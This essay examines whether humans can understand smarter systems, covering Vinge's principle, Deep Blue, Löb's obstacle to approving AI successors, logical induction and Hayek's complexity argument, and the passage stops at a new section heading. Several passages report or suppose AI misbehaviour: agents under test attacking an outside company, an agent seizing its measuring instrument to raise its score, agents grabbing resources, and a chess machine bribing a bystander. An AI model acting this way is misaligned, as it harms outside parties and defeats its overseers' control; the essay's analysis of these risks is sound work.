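# Whether humans can understand a system more intelligent than themselves, and why it matters for engineering AI

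## What it means to understand a more intelligent system

Whether a less intelligent agent can understand a more intelligent one is a question in philosophy and the theory of computation, and it has become a practical question for people who build artificial intelligence (AI). An agent here is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, an animal or a program. Engineers also face the question of whether they must understand a thing to build it well.

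Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if people can come to understand intelligence, a mature science of it is possible. A future generation could use that science to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) without risking its own survival. They add that superintelligence is dangerous whether or not people can understand it, since a machine that nobody could ever understand might still kill everyone. For them, the question matters mainly for deciding what humanity should do after it stops the current race to build such machines.

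Whether a person can understand a more intelligent system depends on what "understand" means, because the word covers several abilities and a person can have one without another. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more reliably than the engineers who designed it, but they understand it fully because they chose every circuit in it and can say what each one is for.

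### Five senses of understanding

At least five different things go by the name:

- *Exact prediction* is saying in advance which action a system will take.
- *Outcome prediction* is saying in advance where a system's actions will lead, without knowing the actions.
- *Understanding of the mechanism* is knowing what the parts of a particular system do and how they produce its behaviour.
- *Understanding of the principle* is knowing why systems of a kind work, without being able to trace every detail of one of them. The economist Friedrich Hayek called this "explanation of the principle".
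- *Checking* is establishing that an answer is correct, whether or not one could have found it or can see why it is so.

Suppose someone enters 7,919 × 6,841 into a calculator. Its designers cannot predict the exact answer as fast as the machine computes it, although they could work out 54,173,879 with a pencil in a few minutes. They can easily predict the outcome, which is that the display will show the correct product. When the agent is smarter than the person predicting it, this mixture of doubt about the next action and confidence in the result is called Vingean uncertainty. The designers are confident because they know the mechanism and also the principle, which is that the rules of place-value arithmetic give correct answers in any device that follows them, whether it uses brass wheels or transistors.

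A person can check a system's answer without knowing how the system found it. Someone who never learnt to extract a cube root can enter 300,763 into a calculator, read off the answer 67, and confirm it by working out 67 × 67 × 67 on paper.

Outside arithmetic, there are other ways to understand something in one sense but not another. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a mother who can predict her grown child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, though she may know nothing about neurons. Her predictions are rough, but she can make them without knowing the mechanism. With fire, people understand the principle but cannot predict every detail. Nobody can look at a burning log and say which splinter will become the first ember to float off to the west. But chemists know that heat breaks up the molecules in the wood, and that the atoms settle into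 more tightly bound arrangements with less potential energy, releasing the difference as more heat. People can use that understanding to start fires, control them and put them to work.

Even knowledge of a mechanism has limits. A differential is the set of gears that lets the driven wheels of a car turn at different speeds. Someone who understands it can say precisely how the gears will turn while their teeth interlock, but cannot predict from that knowledge alone what will happen once the teeth wear down and slip. A simulation of every atom would make better predictions. But the person who understands the gears also knows when that knowledge no longer applies, which is much of what makes it useful.

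An extreme case of checking came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language that lets a simple program check every step. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct and said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, as International Business Times Australia reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians therefore had the strongest assurance that the theorem is true before anyone could fully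 explain why. That understanding may come with time. In October OpenAI, another AI company, had announced an AI proof of a weaker statement, and human experts had worked out the ideas in that proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

A check shows only whether an answer fits the question as written, so someone still has to understand the question. Tom's Guide reports in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* that some AI programs on Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set them to work on open mathematical problems, have produced valid proofs for problems that people had stated wrongly. The people who verified the Riemann proof guarded against this by using two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted.

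People arguing about this subject often switch from one sense of "understand" to another. A calculator's designers understand how it works even though they cannot predict every answer it will give, so being unable to predict what a smarter machine will do next does not show that nobody can know how it works. People also make the opposite mistake when they infer from their knowledge of a general principle that they know what a particular system will do.

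### What philosophers mean by the word

Philosophers of science tend to reserve "understanding" for something narrower than all five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) contrasts it with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand even a small event, such as a cup of coffee spilling, they have to connect it with other events, such as a knee jostling the table. On one group of accounts, a person who understands something grasps which things depend on which, with cause and effect as the main example, and can therefore say what would have happened if things had been different. Robert Nozick similarly wrote that explanation shows a thing's actual connections, while understanding places it in a network of possibilities. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016),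 describes a cluster of abilities that includes following an explanation, giving it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case.

The calculator's designers pass this test easily. In a simple calculator that adds in binary, each stage of the adding circuit receives one digit from each number, plus any carry from the stage to its right, then outputs one digit of the sum and passes any carry to the left. If the wire that carries from the first stage to the second breaks, the calculator will show 1 + 1 as 0 but still get 2 + 1 right, because that sum needs no carry. The designers can work this out without having seen a broken calculator. A shopkeeper who has watched the same calculator give ten thousand correct totals can predict its next total as well as they can, but cannot work out what a broken wire would do.

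By this standard, knowing the mechanism or the principle counts as understanding. Someone who predicts or checks successfully knows that something is so, but may or may not understand it.

A person can also feel that they understand something and be wrong. Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern theory of scientific explanation, was wary of the notion of understanding because an answer can resolve someone's puzzlement and still be useless to science. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. That answers Hempel's worry, but people still have to tell whether they understand something or only feel that they do.

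De Regt also disputes the scientific realists' view that a theory gives understanding only if it is at least approximately true. *Scientific understanding* points to the history and practice of science, where researchers often gain understanding from highly unrealistic or even fictional models. The dispute matters for systems too complicated to describe in full. If a simplified model can give understanding, a person can understand such a system without holding all of it in mind. If the realists are right, the model must at least get the important dependencies right, and someone has to find out which those are.

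### What "more intelligent" means

As a working definition, one system is more intelligent than another if it is better at reaching goals. There is no agreed scale for this, and the comparison can cover one domain or many. A calculator is better than its designers only at arithmetic. A bee's brain suits it to life in a hive but not to building dams. Human ability is more general, since much the same brain that made handaxes later invented farming and nuclear reactors. One system may be better in some domains and worse in others, so there may be no answer to which of two systems is more intelligent overall.

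People can understand a machine that is better than they are at some task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a better example than a calculator, which could be dismissed as merely fast, because chess was long a standard example of a game that demands thought. People wrote Deep Blue's program by hand, and anyone with the training can take a piece of its code, see everything that the piece does and see how it relates to the rest. For this reason, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts Deep Blue among the fully understood AIs that are superhuman in one domain.

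Deep Blue and the calculator only partly answer the objection. Each was good at only one thing and had none of the skills in electronics, programming and the scientific method that its designers used to understand it. A system that surpassed people in every domain would surpass them in those skills too, and the two machines do not show whether people could understand such a system.

### One person or many

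The answer also depends on who is trying to understand. One person working unaided is limited by memory and lifespan. People working together with writing, instruments and computers can understand far more, and most of what humanity knows about complicated things was learned this way.

A project to write a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, divided the work in this way. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich designed a "blueprint" that mapped every statement in the proof and how the statements depend on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend then volunteered to prove one statement each, without needing to follow the whole argument (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Tools can also shorten a proof to a length that is more manageable for people. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally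 unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that a team of mathematicians has compressed Alpöge's 17 million lines to about 76,000. Part of the original length came from how Alpöge worked, and he has said he expects most of it to prove unnecessary (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so the length of a first version is a poor guide to how much there is to understand.

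A group can divide up the work of prediction and checking, because its members can rely on results they get from each other. It is harder to say whether a group can understand, in the philosophers' sense, something that none of its members understands. To grasp how two parts are connected, somebody presumably has to consider both, even if only by reading a summary of each. If each member knows one part and nobody knows how the parts join, the group has the materials for understanding but may not understand the whole.

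When a group uses AI tools to study AI, its claim to understand is only as good as its members' ability to check the tools' output. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a coding benchmark attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that the attack left so much evidence that outside investigators had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which the investigators described as often unreliable.

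### Designed and grown systems

In a designed system, such as a calculator or Deep Blue, people chose and wrote the working parts, each for a known reason. In a grown system, people set up an automatic search that found the working parts. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are grown. A process called training adjusts a vast quantity of numbers inside the model, called weights, which determine what it does. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Axios that developers are much less able to design the specific behaviours of such a model than those of ordinary software, and that "you're sort of growing it". Developers know the model's architecture, the general plan on which they built it, but they cannot tell from it what any particular weight does. They have to try to understand the model's mechanism after training, whereas the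 designers of a calculator come to understand its mechanism as they make it.

### AI at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, AI systems were ahead of most experts on some mathematical and coding tests. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics since September. The Riemann proof was joint work, but Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In scientific programming, EconoTimes's *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the model beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 tasks in a test that gave AI agents up to 12 hours to improve working programs. How far such ability extends is in dispute. OpenAI's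 president, Greg Brockman, said in September that its model GPT-6 Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which is roughly an AI with human-like abilities in all areas. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) claims only that AI has overtaken humans in mathematics, arguably the hardest of their mental endeavours. Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, presents his alarm alongside the possibility that this kind of intelligence is of limited use outside abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that a model able to solve the hardest problems in those fields might still struggle to plan a wedding.

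## Predicting an agent that is smarter than you

Exact prediction is the kind of understanding that a less intelligent observer most clearly cannot have of a more intelligent system. The argument for this is called Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the difficulty in his own work. A writer who does not know what a far cleverer person would do next cannot put it on the page. Vinge never wrote the story he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers mathematics and AI safety, opens with this episode.

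### Vinge's principle

Applied to chess, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a person could predict every move that Deep Blue would make, that person could play as well as Deep Blue, simply by making the move that Deep Blue would have made.
2. The person cannot play as well as Deep Blue.
3. Therefore the person cannot predict every move that Deep Blue would make.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. In chess, it is hard to deny that someone who could perfectly predict a player's moves could play as well as that player, because the only skill is choosing moves. In other activities, knowing what to do is not enough; a spectator can correctly predict that a weightlifter will lift the bar without being able to lift it.

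A club player can predict many of Deep Blue's moves, such as retaking a queen when nothing else makes sense. But she must fail to predict at least some of the moves that make the machine stronger than she is, since otherwise she would play them herself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to predictions made without a machine's help.

Tic-tac-toe shows why the claim needs a complicated domain. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a person who knows the basic strategies can play the game perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw with her. The argument doesn't apply here because the machine plays no better than she does. She may still be unable to predict its first mark, since all nine squares lead to a draw if both sides play well, but none of them can make her lose. She is safe only while the machine can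 affect nothing outside the game. The article imagines a machine that reaches a far richer domain by turning some of its transistors into a radio, getting onto the internet and offering a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

In a comment on Arbital's article, a reader raises a different objection. A programmer with a copy of Deep Blue's code could, in theory, work out its next move with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a programmer who examined one position a second without a break would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years to reproduce three minutes.

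The objection does not refute the principle, because a programmer who can trace the code by hand can also play the moves it produces, which makes her as strong a player as Deep Blue, only slower. She does not foresee the move, because she learns it only by finishing the same calculation. To foresee it, she would need a shorter way to reach the same answer. The reader who made the comment doubts that Deep Blue is really better at chess than people if its only advantage is speed. The principle does not depend on settling that, since a prediction is useful to a player only if it arrives before the clock runs out. Tracing the code also brings little understanding. After a thousand years of arithmetic, the programmer would know that the move was, say, rook to e1, but might not know its purpose.

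Unpredictable behaviour is not by itself a sign of intelligence, though people sometimes treat it as one by reversing Vinge's principle. A chess player who chooses moves by rolling dice is at least as hard to predict as Deep Blue, but loses to almost anybody. A system can also surprise people by searching where they would not look, even if it is less competent than they are overall. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection. They gave it the task of making an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers,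 but no one would call the algorithm smarter than an electrical engineer. According to Arbital, most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are of this kind.

### The same forecast of the move, opposite forecasts of the game

Someone who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict how the game will end. Arbital explains this with a thought experiment in which a novice plays Deep Blue, which has the white pieces. White has 20 legal first moves, and the novice, who has no idea which Deep Blue favours, gives each a probability of 5%. The thought experiment then adds a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities the novice would have given for Deep Blue's move in that position.

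By construction, the novice makes the same forecast of the next move for both players. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue, and she expects RandomBlue to give away its pieces until even she can win. Being unsure of Deep Blue's moves while expecting it to win is called Vingean uncertainty.

Suppose that exactly one of 20 legal moves wins the game and the other 19 lose it, and that Deep Blue can tell which one wins but the novice cannot. She gives each move a 5% chance of being played, yet she is almost certain that Deep Blue will win. RandomBlue also plays each move with a probability of 5%, but it wins only 5% of the time. If winning takes two such moves in succession, it wins once in 400 attempts. The novice's list of probabilities leaves out her knowledge that whichever move Deep Blue plays is probably the winning one. She can know this without having any opinion about the moves themselves.

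A chess novice knows the rules, and the winning move follows from them, but she has not worked it out. An observer with unlimited time to think would work it out and forecast the move with near certainty. Standard probability theory assumes that everyone is logically omniscient, meaning that they know every consequence of what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses a digit of π to show how odd this assumption is. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In standard logic, any true statement implies every other true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. Under the laws of probability, a person must be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. A perfectly rational person would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

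Real reasoners can understand a mechanism without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an absurdly elaborate Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. A person may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because the machine is too complicated to follow. Conversely, a programmer who traced Deep Blue's code could predict its move exactly but might not understand the move.

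### What to conclude from a surprising move

A novice who assigns a 5% probability to every possible chess move is never surprised, because she expects no move less than any other. Someone who has opinions about chess can be surprised by a move, and how she should react depends on who played it.

Suppose she is watching Deep Blue play a grandmaster. Deep Blue can make a sound, ordinary move that would give it a 60% chance of winning, or it can sacrifice its queen. To her the sacrifice looks like a blunder. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it is brilliant, in which case Deep Blue would win 90% of the time. Otherwise it is as bad as it looks, and Deep Blue would win 10% of the time. She trusts Deep Blue to sacrifice the queen only if the sacrifice is brilliant, so she gives that move a probability of 1%. RandomBlue, which copies her forecast, would also sacrifice the queen 1% of the time,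 but whether or not it was a good idea. To isolate the effect of this move, suppose that Deep Blue would take over from RandomBlue right after it.

Before the queen sacrifice, she estimates almost the same chance of winning for both players, at 60.3% for Deep Blue (1% × 90% + 99% × 60%) and 59.5% for RandomBlue. If Deep Blue then sacrifices its queen, she concludes that the sacrifice must be brilliant and raises her estimate to 90%. If RandomBlue does so, she learns nothing about whether the sacrifice is good, and her estimate falls to 10.8% (1% × 90% + 99% × 10%).

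Arbital's explanation for the rise is that Deep Blue plays a move only if it has rated that move above every alternative, including the one the spectator thought best. She may have overrated her favourite, but the surprising move also had to beat all the others, so it is more likely that she underrated the surprising move.

Kasparov revised his opinion of Deep Blue during their 1997 match. The machine avoided a position that offered it a decisive short-term advantage, and he wrote afterwards that it was "showing a very human sense of danger". According to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), he came to believe that the machine could experience human intuition. The strong, unexpected move gave him good reason to think better of the machine's play. It was much weaker evidence that intuition had produced the move, since a program that searches far enough ahead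 can avoid the same danger by calculation.

### Knowing the goal and the competence

The spectator could draw her conclusion only because she knew who was playing. Suppose she sees the sacrifice without knowing whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue made it, and thinks the two equally likely. Each had a 1% chance of making it, so the move doesn't help her tell which player it was. Her estimate is then about 50%, halfway between 90% and 10.8%. She has to learn how competent the player is from something else, such as its results in earlier games or how it works.

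An agent's success is predictable only if its competence is also high relative to the difficulty of the task. Anyone could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat a novice. Against Kasparov it won two games, lost one and drew three, so predicting a win in any given game would usually have been wrong.

To predict the result, a spectator also needs to know the machine's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to steer the game towards a win. If they had reversed that preference, the same search would have been just as skilled at losing. A spectator who knew only that the machine was extremely good at reaching its goal would not have known whether to expect a win or a loss.

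An observer who hasn't been told an agent's goal may be able to infer it from what the agent has done. If one short description fits the results of all its past actions, she can guess that it describes the goal and expect similar results in future. But several goals can fit the same record and later lead to different actions. For example, an AI that aims to raise a score read from a measuring instrument may do the intended work for as long as that is the only way to raise the score. Soares and Fallenstein expect that a very capable agent of this type would find clever ways to seize control of the instrument. Until then, an observer who thought the goal was the work itself would have predicted the agent's behaviour correctly.

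Some predictions about an agent are possible without knowing its goal. An Arbital thought experiment describes people finding a giant alien machine. They could guess that its pipes are metal so that they keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to AI. Nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources, so they expect superintelligent agents to try to acquire resources unless someone has taken care to prevent it. This forecast is weaker than "Deep Blue will win", since it leaves open what the agent would do with the resources. It also applies only to goals ambitious enough for more resources to help, and they would help little if an agent wanted only to finish one crossword.

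### Plans that look worthless until someone explains them

A chess novice who sees a brilliant sacrifice already knows every rule that makes it work, and a teacher could show her the winning lines. Outside games, a good plan may depend on facts the observer has never heard of. In Arbital's example, someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house would understand a proposal to bring in river water and run it over surfaces near the rooms, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them. An air conditioner compresses a vapour, which makes it hot, and lets the heat escape outdoors. It then lets the fluid expand, which makes it cold enough to absorb heat from the room. Someone who does not know that pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, has no reason to expect a metal box with pipes in it to cool anything.

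Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can succeed by means that people could not have invented and would not recognise as good even if they saw them beforehand. This limit is more serious than the one in Vinge's principle, where an observer fails to predict the plan but might still be able to judge it. The medieval reader cannot judge the design either, so he would have no reason to build it even if he happened to think of it.

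Teaching him the missing physics would remove this difficulty for the air conditioner. Schoolchildren learn that compressing a gas heats it, and an 11th-century brain was no worse at learning than a modern one. He could even test part of the lesson himself, because a hand pump grows warm if he works it hard. Once he knew enough physics, he would understand why the machine in the sketch would cool a room and could explain it to his neighbours. So whether an agent is strongly uncontainable depends on what its observers know, which can change as they learn.

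But the remedy works only if somebody knows the physics and teaches it honestly. If the only available teacher is the agent that proposed the plan, the reader must test the lessons independently or he is taking its word. The teaching also comes too late to help with prediction. Before he saw the sketch, he could not have known to study the relation between pressure and temperature, and learning it afterwards does not tell him what other options a better-informed agent may have. The example also cannot show that every missing fact is teachable, because the people of the 11th and 21st centuries belong to the same species.

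People can confidently rule out some surprises. No agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemical reactions do not change atomic nuclei. People know much less about human psychology, so an agent that understood it better might well find ways of influencing them that they could not recognise in advance.

### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

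An engineer has to decide whether to switch on a more intelligent system before it has done anything, so she must reason about it without knowing what actions it will take. Arbital calls this Vingean reflection. Deep Blue's programmers did it successfully. They knew how the program searched through possible continuations of the game, and concluded that it would try to win and would play effectively.

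Soares and Fallenstein consider an AI that does the engineering itself, by designing a more capable successor or rewriting its own code. If people build such a system, the safety of the final result depends on how well the original system reasoned about its changes. The original system cannot approve a successor by checking what the successor would do in every situation, because a system that could predict all of its successor's actions would be at least as smart as the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this observation in 2013 and called it the Vingean principle.

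The parent can reason in general terms. A calculator's designer shows that the display will give the correct product for every pair of numbers, without checking each pair. Similarly, the parent has to show that for every action, if the successor takes it, the action is safe, but it doesn't have to find out which actions the successor will take. Arbital's article describes the successor's actions as appearing only inside quantifiers, which are logical phrases such as "for every" and "there is".

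Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and then Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in a 2015 report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced, studied this problem for agents that act only on formal proofs. Real agents are unlikely to work like that, but engineers do turn to formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and proofs make the difficulty easy to see. Suppose that the parent and the successor both reason from the same theory, T. A theory here is a set of axioms and rules of proof, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Both agents take an action only after proving from T that it is safe. The parent then reasons as follows:

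1. It knows the successor's design, so it can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. It wants to conclude that every action the successor takes really is safe.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs to prove that, for every action, if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.
4. Löb's theorem stands in the way. A consistent theory such as T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for those statements S that T already proves outright.
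5. The parent can therefore trust the successor's proof about a particular action only if it can prove for itself that the action is safe.

That would require the parent to check the successor's actions one at a time, which it cannot do. It also cannot check them all at once, because if T proved the general statement in step 3, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

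Löb's theorem follows in a few lines from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Now add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove S. In doing so it proves its own consistency, because T can derive a contradiction from "S is false" exactly when T can prove S. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

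A parent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker theory, which the parent's theory can prove sound. That successor needs a still weaker theory for its successor, and in the simplest version the sequence of theories ends after a fixed number of generations.

Too much trust leads to a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that naive ways of formalising such an agent either fail to give it the trust it needs or let it put off an important task forever. The second failure is called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed, so it doesn't need to press the button today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way,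 and the button is never pressed. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless series of theories that extend Peano arithmetic, where each theory proves that the next is sound. Such theories have only nonstandard models, meaning that anything satisfying their axioms must contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, "the agent presses the button on some day" can be true because the day is numbered with one of these extra numbers, even though that day never arrives.

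Researchers have since found formal agents that avoid both failures. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a discussion of open problems in the field, nobody considers these constructions definitive, but researchers have not explained clearly enough what is still wrong with them. One concern is whether an agent can trust its own reasoning the way it trusts other reliable parts of the world.

The obstacle from Löb's theorem depends on which theory each agent uses more than on their relative intelligence. The parent would face it even if the successor were an exact copy of itself, or a slower and less intelligent agent that used the same axioms. But the parent could approve a smarter successor, with faster hardware and a far better search method, provided that the successor drew its conclusions from weaker axioms than its own. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a less intelligent mind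 cannot understand a more intelligent one. It limits any reasoner that insists on proof and wants a general assurance about its own axioms. People do not insist on such proof. Most mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic because its axioms seem evident and nobody has found a contradiction in it.

### Trust without proof

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that comes to trust arithmetic, and its own future judgments, in a somewhat similar way. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises the probabilities daily while a slow deductive process proves theorems. They interpret each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a share in a statement with a probability of 50% costs 50 cents. Their logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no efficient trading strategy with limited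 risk can earn unlimited profits at these prices. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work out its trades in polynomial time, a standard measure of feasible computation.

The criterion forces prices to fit patterns before anyone has proved that they hold in a particular case. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, so that exactly one of the statements "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" is true for any given input. If their prices kept adding up to noticeably more than a dollar, a trader could repeatedly sell one share of each, pay out one dollar per set when the program finished, and keep the difference. The market doesn't leave such an opportunity open for ever, so the three probabilities come to add up to 1 long before anyone has run the program. The reasoner can then be in the same position as the chess novice, who is certain that one of the moves wins but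 unsure which.

The algorithm also avoids part of the difficulty with self-trust. Its probability that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic approaches 1, even if that length grows from day to day as fast as any computable function. But its probability that there is no contradiction at any length settles strictly between 0 and 1. This is compatible with Gödel's limit because the algorithm assigns these probabilities without proving that arithmetic is consistent.

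The algorithm's trust in its own later beliefs is the nearest counterpart to what the parent needed in step 3. Roughly, if the algorithm supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, then on that supposition it gives the statement at least about 90% now, without needing to know what it will have discovered by then. The later version has thought for longer, so this is a limited case of a weaker reasoner trusting a stronger one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the shorter paper on the same work, lists this strong self-trust among the algorithm's main properties.

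A reasoner of this kind can handle self-reference, which threatens one that relies on proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true. The algorithm's probabilities for such claims settle so close to 80% that no efficient method can tell which side they will fall on. MIRI's summary describes them as oscillating pseudorandomly around the critical value. Such claims are also why the exact theorem about self-trust uses a blurred test of whether the later probability is above the threshold. Someone who learned for certain that her later probability would be above 80% would know that the claim was false, however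 confident of it she was going to be.

All these results concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and they have only poor bounds on how long its good behaviour takes to appear. The criterion also guarantees little about any particular day. They prove that a reasoner that meets it would still meet it if all its probabilities were set to zero on the 23rd day. An engineer who has to approve a successor on a particular day therefore needs a different kind of assurance.

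The algorithm also makes no decisions, so it does not choose which successor to build. Its self-trust applies to the same algorithm after it has run for longer, but a redesigned successor might reason differently. Garrabrant and colleagues leave it to later research to determine which kinds of reasoner can achieve which forms of self-trust. Even a parent that could rely on all its successor's beliefs would need to know the successor's goal, just as a spectator needs to know whether Deep Blue is playing to win.

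## Arguments from complexity that a mind cannot explain its superior

Someone who cannot predict a smarter agent's next move may still hope to learn how the agent works. Several writers have argued that no mind can fully understand the workings of anything as complex as itself. Most of the mathematics they use is sound, but their arguments are usually weakest where they move from a result about classes, programs or strings of digits to a conclusion about understanding.

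### Hayek's classifying machine

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the brain sorts what the senses deliver, Friedrich Hayek held that to explain an event is to build a model of it in the brain. A person with such a model can say which elements the event depends on, and what would have happened if one of them had been different. This is close to what philosophers of science mean by understanding. His argument runs as follows:

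1. Building a model is a kind of classification, in which the brain sorts many elements at once by how they behave in different circumstances.
2. Anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects it classifies.
3. An agent can therefore fully explain only things that are less complex than itself.
4. So a human brain cannot fully explain its own workings, or those of anything equally complex.

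Hayek supports the claim about classifiers with a counting argument. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it. If an object may or may not fall under each of ten headings, there are 1,024 possible kinds of object, and the apparatus needs a different response for each. He measures the complexity of the apparatus by this larger number. His simplest example is a machine that sorts things by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths even though each thing has only one.

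This is the weakest premise, because it uses different measures of complexity for the object and the apparatus. A machine that sorts by ten yes-or-no properties needs only ten detectors, whose combined settings give the 1,024 responses. If the same measure is used for both, whether parts (ten each) or possible combinations (1,024 each), the machine has to match the object but does not have to exceed it.

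In another of Hayek's examples, a calculator whose display stops at 999,999,999 cannot compute how many different calculations it can perform. It can add 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers to get 999,999,999, and the pairs for all possible totals number 500,000,000 squared, or 250 quadrillion, which is too large for the display. But a person can multiply 5 by 5 on the same calculator and add sixteen zeros on paper. She can use a short rule that covers all the additions instead of considering them one at a time. So although the display limits what the machine can show at once, a person can use the machine to find an answer that doesn't fit on it.

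A universal Turing machine is a more general counterexample. It is a fixed and fairly simple device that can imitate any other computing machine step by step, however complicated, if it has a description of that machine and enough tape. Hayek could reply that the description on the tape counts as part of the apparatus. In that case the limit is on storage, which people extend with writing and computers.

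Hayek thought that each mental event is defined by its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining them all. According to Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, Joaquín Fuster warned that a network as densely connected as Hayek's risked a "connective explosion", then conceded that he may have exaggerated the danger, because connectivity falls off rapidly with distance from an active part of the brain. If influence falls off in the same way, an explanation of one process can leave out most of the others and lose little, though it would still not be the full explanation Hayek had in mind.

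Hayek thought people could still have an explanation of the principle. Someone who knows the principle of clockwork can explain how it turns a pair of hands at a constant speed, but cannot predict exactly how fast a particular clock will run before it is built. Most people who know how a steam engine works understand it this way. Hayek held that principle and detail differ in degree, and that strictly speaking every explanation is of the principle, since it covers only what many cases have in common. He offered his own theory of the mind as an explanation of this kind. Such an explanation should survive errors of detail, and his partly has. Marsh reports that Gerald Edelman found an empirical fault in its account of how connections between neurons change, and that Fuster thought Hayek's knowledge of neural processes sketchy, but Fuster did not think such failings invalidated the general model.

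### States, compression and classes of automata

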